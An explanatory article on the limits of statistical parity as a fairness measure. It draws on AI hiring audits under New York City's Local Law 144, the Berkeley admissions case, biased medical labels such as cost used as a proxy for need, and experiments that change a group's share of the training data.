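Of the 1,746 positions, 772 were tested for adverse impact against Black applicants, and 82 of those 772 (10.62%) had it. Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's article gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, with 17 positions having it against women and one against men.

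If the models had recommended Black applicants for the 82 positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants. That shortfall averages 29 percentage points in those positions and about 7 points across all applications from Black applicants, which is close to the pooled gap.

Dilution therefore seems to explain most of the contrast between the pooled and separate results. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Bana said that gaps cancelling between warehouse and finance jobs were "roughly the pattern we found". The published counts show little such cancelling, since only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants. But smaller gaps in favour of Black applicants could still be common among the positions that passed.

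Grouping positions by occupation still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In management jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.873, above the 0.8 threshold, although 14.7% of the positions tested had adverse impact against them. The occupation-level ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, for Black and Asian applicants, and that occupation had ten or fewer tested positions for each group.

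The results have limits. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Only 16% gave the United States as their country and more than half gave no country, so the study applies an American legal standard to a partly foreign pool. It also does not measure how well any applicant would have done the job. Adverse impact can start a legal inquiry, but an employer can defend a screening method that serves a business need. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the same need.

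Neither pooled nor separate rates can reveal another harm, which is that some people are rejected from every position they apply to. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, the rate of complete rejection matched what independent decisions would produce. Some pymetrics clients shared a model, so anyone who applied to two clients with the same model received the same score from both.

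### Why the vendor's own test missed the gaps

pymetrics tests its models against the four-fifths rule before clients use them. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, examined the code in an audit that pymetrics funded, and found that it did what the company said. The company runs each new model on a test sample, typically of more than 10,000 past players, and does not deploy a model whose lowest ratio is below 0.8.

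The test sample has equal numbers from each protected group, so its representation rate is 1. But it is drawn from the company's database of players, not from the people who apply for a particular job. The Black and White applicants to one bank's graduate scheme may differ from each other in ways that Black and White players in general do not. A model can therefore pass the parity check on the balanced sample and fail it on real applicants, which is probably what happened here. pymetrics also said it rechecked models on real applicants every year, but Wilson and colleagues did not audit that step.

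Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the 2026 study in Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

### New York City's audit rule

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. BABL AI's audit of pymetrics, *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), is dated six days earlier.

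The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the method. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these.

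The rule allows an auditor to combine records from several employers. In its worked example, a vendor provides such records and the auditor adds them all into one table, which has no column for the employer or the position. The tool selected 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the example "appears to indicate all the data should be merged together".

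The city department's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), is more explicit in allowing companies that hire for different positions to rely on a shared audit, with "no additional requirement" that they used the tool for the same type of position. Each company must have contributed its own data or be new to the tool. An auditor who followed this guidance could put jobs X and Y in one table and publish an impact ratio of 1.00 for both groups.

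The required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor can add results for each position. Bana recommends that employers require these results in their contracts with vendors. But Local Law 144 requires no action after an audit, so a bad result would not by itself require an employer to stop using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The agency now has a new commissioner and more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't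 Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would not change the pooling unless the city also changed its guidance.

### Splitting the data too finely

SPD is less reliable when calculated separately for each position, because its standard error grows as groups shrink. Suppose a position has 15 applicants from each of two groups, and a fair model has a 58% chance of recommending each person. In about 45% of such positions, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance. A significance test removes most of these false alarms but also misses real discrimination, because with 15 applicants in each group, a gap must reach about 36 percentage points to be significant.

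More than half of the pymetrics positions, 974 of 1,746, were not tested for adverse impact against Black applicants. A passing result for a position with few applicants is also weak evidence of fairness. For these reasons, and because many applicants did not report their race, Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total.

The choice of comparison group adds more noise. Both the study and the city's rule divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. When several groups are small, that highest rate is partly due to chance, which lowers the other groups' ratios even under a fair model.

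In the city's second worked example, an employer has 168 scored applicants, and the 75% rate in one of the two top categories comes from three out of four people. The rule lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but four people are 2.4% of 168, so auditors must include this category. In the pooled example, an auditor could leave out 41 Native American applicants because they are 1.6% of the total. A minimum number of people would work better than a percentage. The department has set no standard for statistical significance.

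An auditor can recover some precision by averaging the within-position gaps, as the first sum in the SPD formula does. For jobs X and Y, this average is −0.18, while the pooled SPD is zero. The average uses all the data, so it is far less noisy than the gap for any single position, but gaps in opposite directions can still cancel.

### Berkeley admissions and conditional parity

Comparing groups within each position checks for a form of conditional statistical parity. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines this as equal rates for all groups after controlling for a limited set of "legitimate" factors. This means r_d must equal r_a at every value of a factor L, which here is the position. In the paper's criminal justice example, a court would detain Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at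 equal rates.

Deciding what counts as legitimate is the hard part. The best-known case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973, when the university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) compared men's and women's admission rates within each department. Of the 85 departments they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six significantly fewer men.

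The six largest departments make the pattern easy to see.

| Department | Men admitted / applied | Women admitted / applied | SPD, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 / 825 (62%) | 89 / 108 (82%) | +0.20 |
| B | 353 / 560 (63%) | 17 / 25 (68%) | +0.05 |
| C | 120 / 325 (37%) | 202 / 593 (34%) | −0.03 |
| D | 138 / 417 (33%) | 131 / 375 (35%) | +0.02 |
| E | 53 / 191 (28%) | 94 / 393 (24%) | −0.04 |
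| F | 22 / 373 (6%) | 24 / 341 (7%) | +0.01 |
| All six | 1,198 / 2,691 (45%) | 557 / 1,835 (30%) | −0.14 |

Half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with 7% of the women. If each department had admitted women at the same rate as men, 555 women would have got in, compared with the 557 who did. The gap within departments is therefore close to zero, and the difference in where men and women applied accounts for nearly all of the overall −0.14 gap.

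This is evidence that the admissions committees, taken together, did not favour men, but it is weaker than it looks because the table doesn't include applicants' qualifications. If the women who applied to department A were much stronger candidates than the men, even their 82% admission rate could be too low.

The department-level comparison also doesn't clear the university or the education system. Bickel and colleagues argued that upbringing and schooling steered women towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded. If a teacher discouraged a girl from mathematics, she was less likely to apply to an engineering department ten years later. An analyst who treats the department as a legitimate factor removes the effect of that discouragement from the comparison. Controlling for prior convictions raises the same problem when the police have watched one group more closely than another.

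The same mistake can hide discrimination by the organisation under audit. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications apply to a company. A recruiter sends 80 of the men and 20 of the women to a department that hires 50% of its candidates, and the rest to one that hires 10%. Each department treats men and women identically, so conditional parity holds. Yet the company hires 42 men and 18 women, an SPD of −0.24, and the recruiter's assignments cause the whole gap.

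In that company the pooled figure shows the discrimination and the separate figures don't, the reverse of jobs X and Y. An auditor needs both, and has to find out who decided which job each person was considered for. The separate figures are the fairer test of the employer if applicants chose freely, but if the employer or its recruiter assigned them to jobs, the auditor needs to audit those assignments too.

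## Medical labels that record care received instead of need

Hospital records list the diseases doctors found and the care somebody paid for. People who can't easily get to a doctor have fewer diagnoses and lower bills than equally sick people who can. A label built from such records mixes illness with access to care, and the two can offset each other, leaving SPD near zero.

### Parity produced by missed diagnoses

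Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients from each of two groups. A disease affects 50% of the disadvantaged group and 40% of the advantaged group. As in the chest X-ray data, the favourable label is a diagnosis. Doctors diagnose all 400 cases in the advantaged group but miss 100 of the 500 cases in the disadvantaged group. The dataset then has 400 diagnoses for each group, so SPD is 0 and the representation rate is 1. Yet 100 sick people, all from the disadvantaged group, are labelled "healthy".

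If doctors make no false diagnoses, a group's recorded rate is its true rate, p, times the share of its cases that doctors find, c. So

SPD on labels = p_d × c_d − p_a × c_a,

which is zero whenever c_d ÷ c_a = p_a ÷ p_d. In the example both ratios are 0.8. An exact match would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation is likely, because poor access to care both makes people sicker and leaves more of their illness undiagnosed.

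A model that reproduces these labels perfectly has an equal opportunity difference of 0 when tested on them. But it identifies only 400 of the 500 true cases in the disadvantaged group and all 400 in the advantaged group, a difference of −0.20. Testing on other records from the same clinic would not reveal this gap, because the same doctors labelled them. When researchers deliberately mislabel one group's positive cases, as in the experiments in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), the loss of accuracy can fall mainly on that group.

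Official formulas have also caused missed diagnoses. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, describe how a standard formula for estimating kidney function raised Black patients' results by about 16%, delaying diagnoses and access to transplants. Doctors usually suspect chronic kidney disease when the estimate is below 60, so a Black patient with an unadjusted value of 55 received a result of 64 and looked healthy.

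Lung tests had a similar race adjustment, based partly on a 1974 comparison of Black and White asbestos workers. Two professional societies endorsed race-neutral equations in 2023. According to one estimate that Horsfall and colleagues cite, the change would double the number of Black adults eligible for compensation for lung impairment and cut the number of White adults by 25%. SPD on the label "impaired" would therefore change without any change in patients' lungs. The same diagnosis can also make a patient less likely to be offered treatment. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, the race-neutral results reduced referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%.

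### Real differences in disease rates

Some diseases really are more common in one group than in another. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the example of prostate cancer, which is the second most common cancer in men and rare in women, and calls it "meaningless" to demand equal rates of positive predictions for disease.

If 10% of one group of 1,000 people and 20% of another group of 1,000 have a disease, and doctors diagnose everyone correctly, SPD is −0.10 and accurately reflects the difference in disease rates. Changing the labels could bring SPD to zero, but it would make them less accurate. Labeling 100 healthy people in the first group as sick would make half of that group's positive labels false, and the alternative is to remove 100 of the second group's 200 correct diagnoses.

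Deleting records also does damage, even though every remaining label is correct. Removing 500 of the first group's 900 healthy members raises its recorded disease rate to 20% and its recorded odds of disease from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. A model that can identify the group will then overestimate its members' risk, predicting about 49% for a patient whose real risk is 30%.

*FAIRLABEL* (2023) proposes a method for flipping labels to reduce disparities, but acknowledges that nobody can measure the share of correct flips in real-world data. Its evaluation on real data has to rely on fairness measures such as statistical parity, which flipping labels would improve even if the original gap were genuine.

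### What SPD on labels can establish

SPD on labels measures only how far the recorded rates differ. Without outside knowledge, neither a zero nor a gap shows whether doctors treated the groups equally. Random assignment provided that knowledge in the résumé experiment, but clinics have no equivalent because nobody assigns race or illness at random.

Stating a range for the recording error partly addresses this problem. Suppose both groups have a recorded rate of 40%, there are no false diagnoses, and doctors find at least 80% of cases in each group. Each true rate then lies between 40% and 50%, so the true difference could be anything from −0.10 to +0.10. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) applies a similar analysis to error rates in the COMPAS criminal justice records. It finds that, under some assumptions about unrecorded reoffending, the true disparity could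 have the opposite sign to the observed one.

Stronger assumptions give a more precise answer. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) estimates the ratio of two groups' true rates of a condition without knowing either rate. The method assumes that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition whatever their group, and that each group's recorded cases are a random sample of its true cases. The second assumption fails if doctors identify severe cases more often than mild ones, which they usually do.

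The most direct solution is to test a random sample from each group in the same way. For the clinic above, testing 400 people per group would give a standard error of about 0.035, so a ten-point difference in disease rates would probably show up. Unbiased labels on even part of the data are also useful later, for setting a model's cut-off. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast scans, found that how well a model classified each group depended notably on whether the researchers had set its cut-off using unbiased labels.

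### Medical cost as a measure of need

The best-known medical example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "care management" programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and additional appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

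The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Its developers used cost as a proxy for health need.

The score was close to fair as a forecast of cost. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Among people with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how sick they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes of the lower spending, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination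 by doctors.

The averages for the whole sample show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Average per patient-year | White | Black | Black ÷ White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cost | $7,540 | $8,442 | 1.12 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Share with high blood pressure | 29% | 44% | 1.52 |
| Share with kidney failure | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1.84 |
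| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 | 0.87 |

Black patients had 58% more conditions but only 12% higher costs. A check on the cost label alone would have shown a small gap in Black patients' favour, because patients with high predicted costs get extra help.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and examined the 3% of patients each model scored highest. The selection rates below were calculated from their results, assuming that Black patients made up 11.9% of the test data, the same share as in the full sample.

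| Label | Black share of those selected | Black patients selected | White patients selected | SPD on predictions | Statistical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% | +0.006 | 0.83 |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 5.3% | 2.7% | +0.026 | 0.51 |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 6.7% | 2.5% | +0.042 | 0.37 |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients but made the parity scores worse. The model trained on cost passes the four-fifths threshold, while the model trained on chronic conditions fails it badly, apparently because it selects White patients at a lower rate than Black patients. An auditor who chose a label by these scores would have chosen cost.

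The new label made the model worse at the original task of finding high-cost patients. The patients whom the conditions model selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. But they also accounted for 14.8% of active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the cost model.

The study's most quoted figure, a rise in the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation with the original algorithm, not from changing the label. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick.

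The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because a condition counts only after someone diagnoses it. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the real difference was larger than the table shows. Laboratory results and vital signs depend less on a doctor's judgment, and they also indicate greater need among Black patients, who had higher blood pressure and worse blood sugar control than White patients with the same scores.

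### Learning curves as a test of labels

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing cost with detailed health records. A more recent method, AEquity, looks for suspicious labels by measuring how hard each group's data are to learn. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group. For the cost data they used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the total.
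2. For each group and label, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses records and then reconstructs them, on samples of increasing size.
3. Plot the reconstruction error against the sample size and use the curvature of the line to estimate how many records the network needs before it begins to generalise. The AEq value is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so an increase of one means twice as many records.
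4. Repeat the calculation with the groups combined.

If combining the groups lowers the value to or below that of the better-sampled group, the groups resemble each other and the problem is sampling, so collecting balanced data should help. If the combined value is close to or above the higher of the two groups' values, the disease looks different in the two groups, which the researchers call complexity bias. A large difference between groups with the same label suggests that the label means different things for each group, and the remedy is to choose the label with the smallest difference.

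On Obermeyer and colleagues' data, the method favoured the same label as they did. The differences between Black and White patients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, come from an earlier version of the study, *An AI-Guided Data Centric Strategy to Detect and Mitigate Biases* (2023).

| Label | Patients classed as high risk | Patients classed as low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.57) | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.90) |
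| Avoidable cost | 0.41 (0.32 to 0.49) | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.92) |
| Active chronic conditions | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.43) |

A difference of 0.47 means one group needs about 39% more records than the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference is indistinguishable from zero among high-risk patients but not among low-risk patients.

The second dataset was MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the AEq value was 10.10 (10.01 to 10.18) for Black patients and 9.50 (9.44 to 9.58) for White patients. This difference of 0.60 is larger than the one used as evidence against total cost as a label. But the combined value was only 9.44 (9.35 to 9.52), so the researchers diagnosed a sampling problem. They did not test the X-ray labels for bias because they had no better labels to compare them with. A difference between groups is therefore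 not enough to identify label bias.

Collecting data as AEquity recommended reduced the gap in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5% across nine findings. For pneumothorax the reduction was 49.4%, with an interval of 49.3% to 49.5%, which is implausibly narrow because the AUCs behind it are uncertain by one or two points in each direction. The benefit was smaller with a larger model, a vision transformer. Its pneumothorax gap fell only from 0.074 to 0.070, and its AUC fell slightly for both groups.

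The third dataset was NHANES, a US health survey with 47,261 records in this analysis. Gulamali and colleagues compared death within one year and death within five years as labels for a mortality model. The difference in AEq between Black and White people was 1.00 (0.83 to 1.17) for the one-year label and 0.60 (0.52 to 0.68) for the five-year label, so they chose the five-year label. They then prioritized data from Black people and reported that the AUC gap shrank by up to 80%, or 0.08 (0.07 to 0.09).

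This result is harder to interpret than the cost result. The five-year values are 6.60 for Black people and 7.00 for White people. They differ by 0.40, but the reported difference is 0.60. The text also describes the combined value as larger than both, although it is 7.00, the same as the value for White people. The study's pseudocode prioritizes the group with the higher value for data collection, which would have been White people.

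It is also unclear what "label bias" means in the mortality comparison, because deaths within one year and within five years are both facts, and neither label needs to contain errors. The cost study had blood tests and diagnoses to show which label was closer to need. The mortality comparison has no such independent measure. It shows that the five-year label differs less across groups than the one-year label, but that doesn't necessarily make it fairer.

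SPD needs only the protected attribute and the label, while AEquity also needs the patients' other features, several candidate labels and repeated training runs. AEquity can only choose among the labels it is given, so if all of them are distorted, someone has to pay experts to produce new ones. It also can't identify the cause of a difference without data on that cause, such as data on access to care.

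It might also miss the clinic's problem. If doctors overlook cases at random, the patients they diagnose still resemble the true cases as a whole, so the learning curve for diagnosed patients should barely change. The missed cases could add variety to the group labeled healthy, but the study did not test this.

### Parity on predictions when labels are suspect

SPD can be computed on predictions without true labels, so some researchers prefer it when the recorded labels may be unreliable. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend it where measurement is flawed, as in arrest records from neighbourhoods that police patrol more heavily. They argue that treating the groups equally is most suitable when nobody knows how much actual reoffending differs by race.

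*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) defines a group's selection rate over all its members, qualified or not, so correcting the labels doesn't change the rate if the predictions stay the same.

But the model still learned from the suspect labels. A model that copies the clinic's records selects 40% of each group and has an SPD of zero on predictions, but it leaves out the same 100 sick people. A good score on predictions therefore doesn't mean the labels did no harm.

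Using parity as a target also assumes that the groups' true rates are equal, or should be treated as equal. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) calls this assumption WAE, for "we're all equal". *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) studies when requiring parity can recover the best classifier for the true, unbiased data. Its proof makes a similar assumption, that this classifier already satisfies parity.

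Equal true rates are not enough if the people in the dataset are a skewed selection. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves that when selection has affected one group and not the other, even a fair model can show a gap between them on the biased data. The cost study, for instance, included only people with insurance and a primary care doctor, so it provides little evidence about people who had neither.

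The assumption of equal need was false in the cost study, because Black patients were sicker as a group. Exact parity would have meant selecting 3% of each group. For the model trained on total cost, this would have lowered the Black selection rate from 3.5% to 3% and the Black share of the programme from 14.1% to 11.9%.

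## Changing a group's share of the training data

Better labels are expensive, and collecting more records of a neglected group is often easier. The usual argument is that a model learns a group better from more examples, so a higher representation rate should narrow the gap in errors. Researchers have tested this by changing how many records a group has in the training data while keeping the test data fixed. Their results conflict, mainly because a group's share matters a great deal for some models and datasets and hardly at all for others.

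### Removing a group

Ceccon and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, on seven datasets. Five are tables: Adult, COMPAS, Folktables, German credit and Crime, which describes US communities instead of people. The other two contain medical images, with chest X-rays in the NIH dataset and photographs of skin conditions in Fitzpatrick17k. Adult is split once by sex and once by marital status, which makes eight comparisons.

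In each comparison, the researchers removed none, 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They tested the models on a random sample of the original data and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The models did not receive the protected attribute as an input. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept every record but changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones.

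The table gives the average equal opportunity difference. It omits the sign because the model identified a smaller share of the disadvantaged group's positive cases in every comparison. The models are logistic regression for the tabular datasets and neural networks for the image datasets. The last column is the AUC of a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the other features.

| Dataset and grouping | Original training data | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
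|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
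| Fitzpatrick17k, skin tone | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the whole group clearly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, Adult by sex and the chest X-rays. The effect on Adult was larger for the other models: 0.10 to 0.30 for a random forest and 0.08 to 0.25 for a support vector classifier.

Removing 80% of the women from Adult, however, left the logistic regression's gap at 0.09. The representation rate fell from 0.47 to about 0.09, but the roughly 2,300 women still in the training data were apparently enough to prevent the jump seen when all women were removed. Adult's family relationship feature has separate values for "husband" and "wife". A likely explanation for the jump is that a model trained only on men learns that husbands often earn a lot but learns nothing about wives.

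In the Adult dataset, the gap between married people and others shrank when the training data included only married people. The model then correctly identified 37% of the high earners among unmarried and divorced people, up from 29%. In the dataset, 45% of married people are high earners, compared with 7% of the others, so a model trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more often.

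Some of the flat results are weak evidence because the test sets are small. The German credit test sets hold about 100 people each. About 19 are 25 or younger, and about 11 of those have the good label. One person more or less moves the younger group's result by nine percentage points, and the gap's standard deviation across repetitions was 0.13, so a moderate effect would not show up. The experiment also changes two things at once, because removing a group makes the training data both smaller and less balanced.

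SPD on the models' predictions was a poor guide to these changes. When women were missing from Adult's training data, the random forest's SPD went only from −0.18 to −0.21, while its equal opportunity difference tripled. Leaving dark-skinned patients out of the skin photographs used for training improved the network's SPD from −0.15 to −0.09, although the share of their tumours it found fell from 61% to 58%.

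### Flipped labels and proxies

Label errors did far more damage. Flipping 20% of the women's favourable labels in Adult widened the gap as much as removing every woman had. The share of high-earning women the model identified fell from 53% to 40%, and to 5% when all of those labels were flipped. The share for men stayed at about 60%.

Removing a given percentage of records is not comparable to flipping the same percentage of labels, and few real datasets come close to having every positive label flipped. The 20% column is more realistic, and it shows statistically significant increases in four of the eight comparisons: both Adult groupings, the chest X-rays and the skin photographs.

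The damage depended on proxies, because a model can apply a group's false labels to that group only if it can distinguish the group's members from other people. The four comparisons with a proxy strength above 0.9 had the largest gaps when all the labels were flipped. To check that proxies were responsible, Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute one at a time. As the proxies weakened, the same number of flipped labels had less effect on the gap.

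False labels still do harm when proxies are weak, but the harm is spread across both groups. When all the favourable COMPAS labels for Black defendants were flipped, logistic regression correctly identified only 7% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 68%, and 22% of the white ones, down from 85%, so the gap between the groups hardly changed. The support vector classifier predicted the favourable outcome for essentially nobody, which made both its equal opportunity difference and its SPD on predictions zero.

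### Badly labelled records or none

Adding a group with unreliable labels could be worse than leaving it out if false labels do more harm than missing records. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by flipping 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels and comparing models trained with and without the group. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons.

The evidence for this finding is weaker than the count suggests, because in five of those six comparisons the difference was smaller than its own standard deviation. For Adult by sex, it was 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The exception was Adult by marital status, where leaving the group out narrowed the gap by 0.13. But leaving it out also narrowed the gap by 0.07 when the labels were unchanged, so the flipped labels account for only about half of the benefit. The experiment shows that more records can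 fail to help when their labels are bad, but it is weaker support for excluding any group.

The test sets that Ceccon and colleagues call "unbiased" are simple random samples of the original data, with the original labels. The tests therefore measure the effect of the errors that the researchers added, on top of whatever errors were already there. COMPAS labels still depend on whom the police arrested, and software extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports. As in the résumé experiment, a test on labels with the same bias as the training data would miss the harm.

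### A profile of three biases

Most organisations have no cleaner test data. For them, Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile" that uses only the dataset itself. It consists of three numbers:

- the representation difference, the comparison of group shares described earlier
- the proxy strength shown in the table above
- the separation difference, which is meant to reveal label bias.

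To calculate the separation difference, an analyst first trains a model to predict the label. The analyst then finds how often the model ranks a positive case from the advantaged group above a negative case from the disadvantaged group, and subtracts the same figure with the groups swapped. If these are 0.92 and 0.80, the result is 0.12. Next, the analyst subtracts the AUC within the disadvantaged group from the AUC within the advantaged group, say 0.88 − 0.82 = 0.06. The separation difference is the average of the two results, 0.09. A high value means the model is worse at telling the disadvantaged group's positives from negatives.

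When the researchers introduced each bias artificially, the measure for that bias rose and the other two stayed fairly flat. The exception was COMPAS, where the separation difference barely changed when labels were flipped. The profile was also useful for choosing repairs. It showed strong proxies for marital status in Adult, where removing the most correlated feature greatly reduced unfairness. In Folktables, where proxies are weak, the same repair had almost no effect.

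Like SPD, the separation difference can be high even when every label is correct. If one group really has a higher base rate, a good model will tend to give its members higher scores, which raises the first of the two results. The high value for Adult by marital status, which Ceccon and colleagues read as label bias, could largely reflect the real difference in incomes. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ, and they set no thresholds for any of the three numbers.

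### Why equal numbers need not give equal errors

A theorem in Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, gives a reason why balance can fail even with plenty of records. Suppose each person has a score, and the label is positive when the score plus some random noise passes a threshold. The noise has standard deviation s_d in the disadvantaged group and s_a in the advantaged one. A model that learns each group's threshold from n examples will miss it by a random amount with a standard deviation of s ÷ √n. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap between the groups' errors is therefore

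√(2/π) × ( s_d ÷ √n_d − s_a ÷ √n_a ).

It is zero when n_d ÷ n_a = s_d² ÷ s_a². A group with twice the noise of the other needs four times as many records, which gives a representation rate of 0.25.

We learn little from the representation rate here. In a hypothetical dataset of 2,000 records, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in one group and 1 in the other.

| Records, noisier group | Records, quieter group | Representation rate | Expected gap |
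|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.025 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.060 |

The best and worst allocations have the same representation rate, because the rate doesn't show which group is larger. Reaching a gap of zero may also be impossible in practice if the noisier group is a small minority, because it would require collecting four times as many records from that group as from the majority.

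The formula is more useful for explanation than for setting each group's share. The proof uses a separate threshold for each group, whereas many real models apply one rule to everyone. The gap is measured in units of the score and includes only the error in locating the threshold. Even a perfectly placed threshold misclassifies people whose labels have been flipped by noise. If scores are spread evenly around the threshold, a group with twice the noise has twice as many of these mistakes, and adding records does not remove them. The theorem also assumes that the noise is random, so it does not cover label bias.

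Borza and colleagues tested the idea on Adult by varying each group's share of a fixed number of training records from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. Except near the extremes, the share had little effect on either group's results, which agrees with the result of removing 80% of the women. Increasing the model's capacity helped more. With gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, using deeper and more numerous trees generally narrowed the gaps between groups at any share. Overall accuracy tended to rise as well, though the largest models had a somewhat lower AUC. They warn that extra complexity won't always help, and that a group may need more informative features instead of more records.

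### Sampling people and sampling hospitals

The experiments so far assume that someone can pick records one at a time. But medical studies usually recruit through hospitals, so a researcher who wants more patients from one group has to go to a hospital that treats many of them.

Borza and colleagues compared the two approaches on 48,612 intensive care records from many hospitals, using training samples of 2,000. When they picked individual patients from the whole pool, a group's AUC tended to rise with its share of the training data, or at least not to fall. But the gains could be small, and age was the only attribute for which any mix gave the two groups equal AUCs. For ethnicity and sex, one group had better results with every mix.

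The pattern did not hold when they chose hospitals instead. In the comparisons by ethnicity and by sex, raising a group's share of the training data above its share of the test data made the predictions worse for everyone, including that group. The chart's caption contradicts the text about which panels show which kind of sampling, so the finer details are uncertain. Choosing a hospital for its patients' ethnicity also changes the mix of illnesses, treatments and record-keeping in the data.

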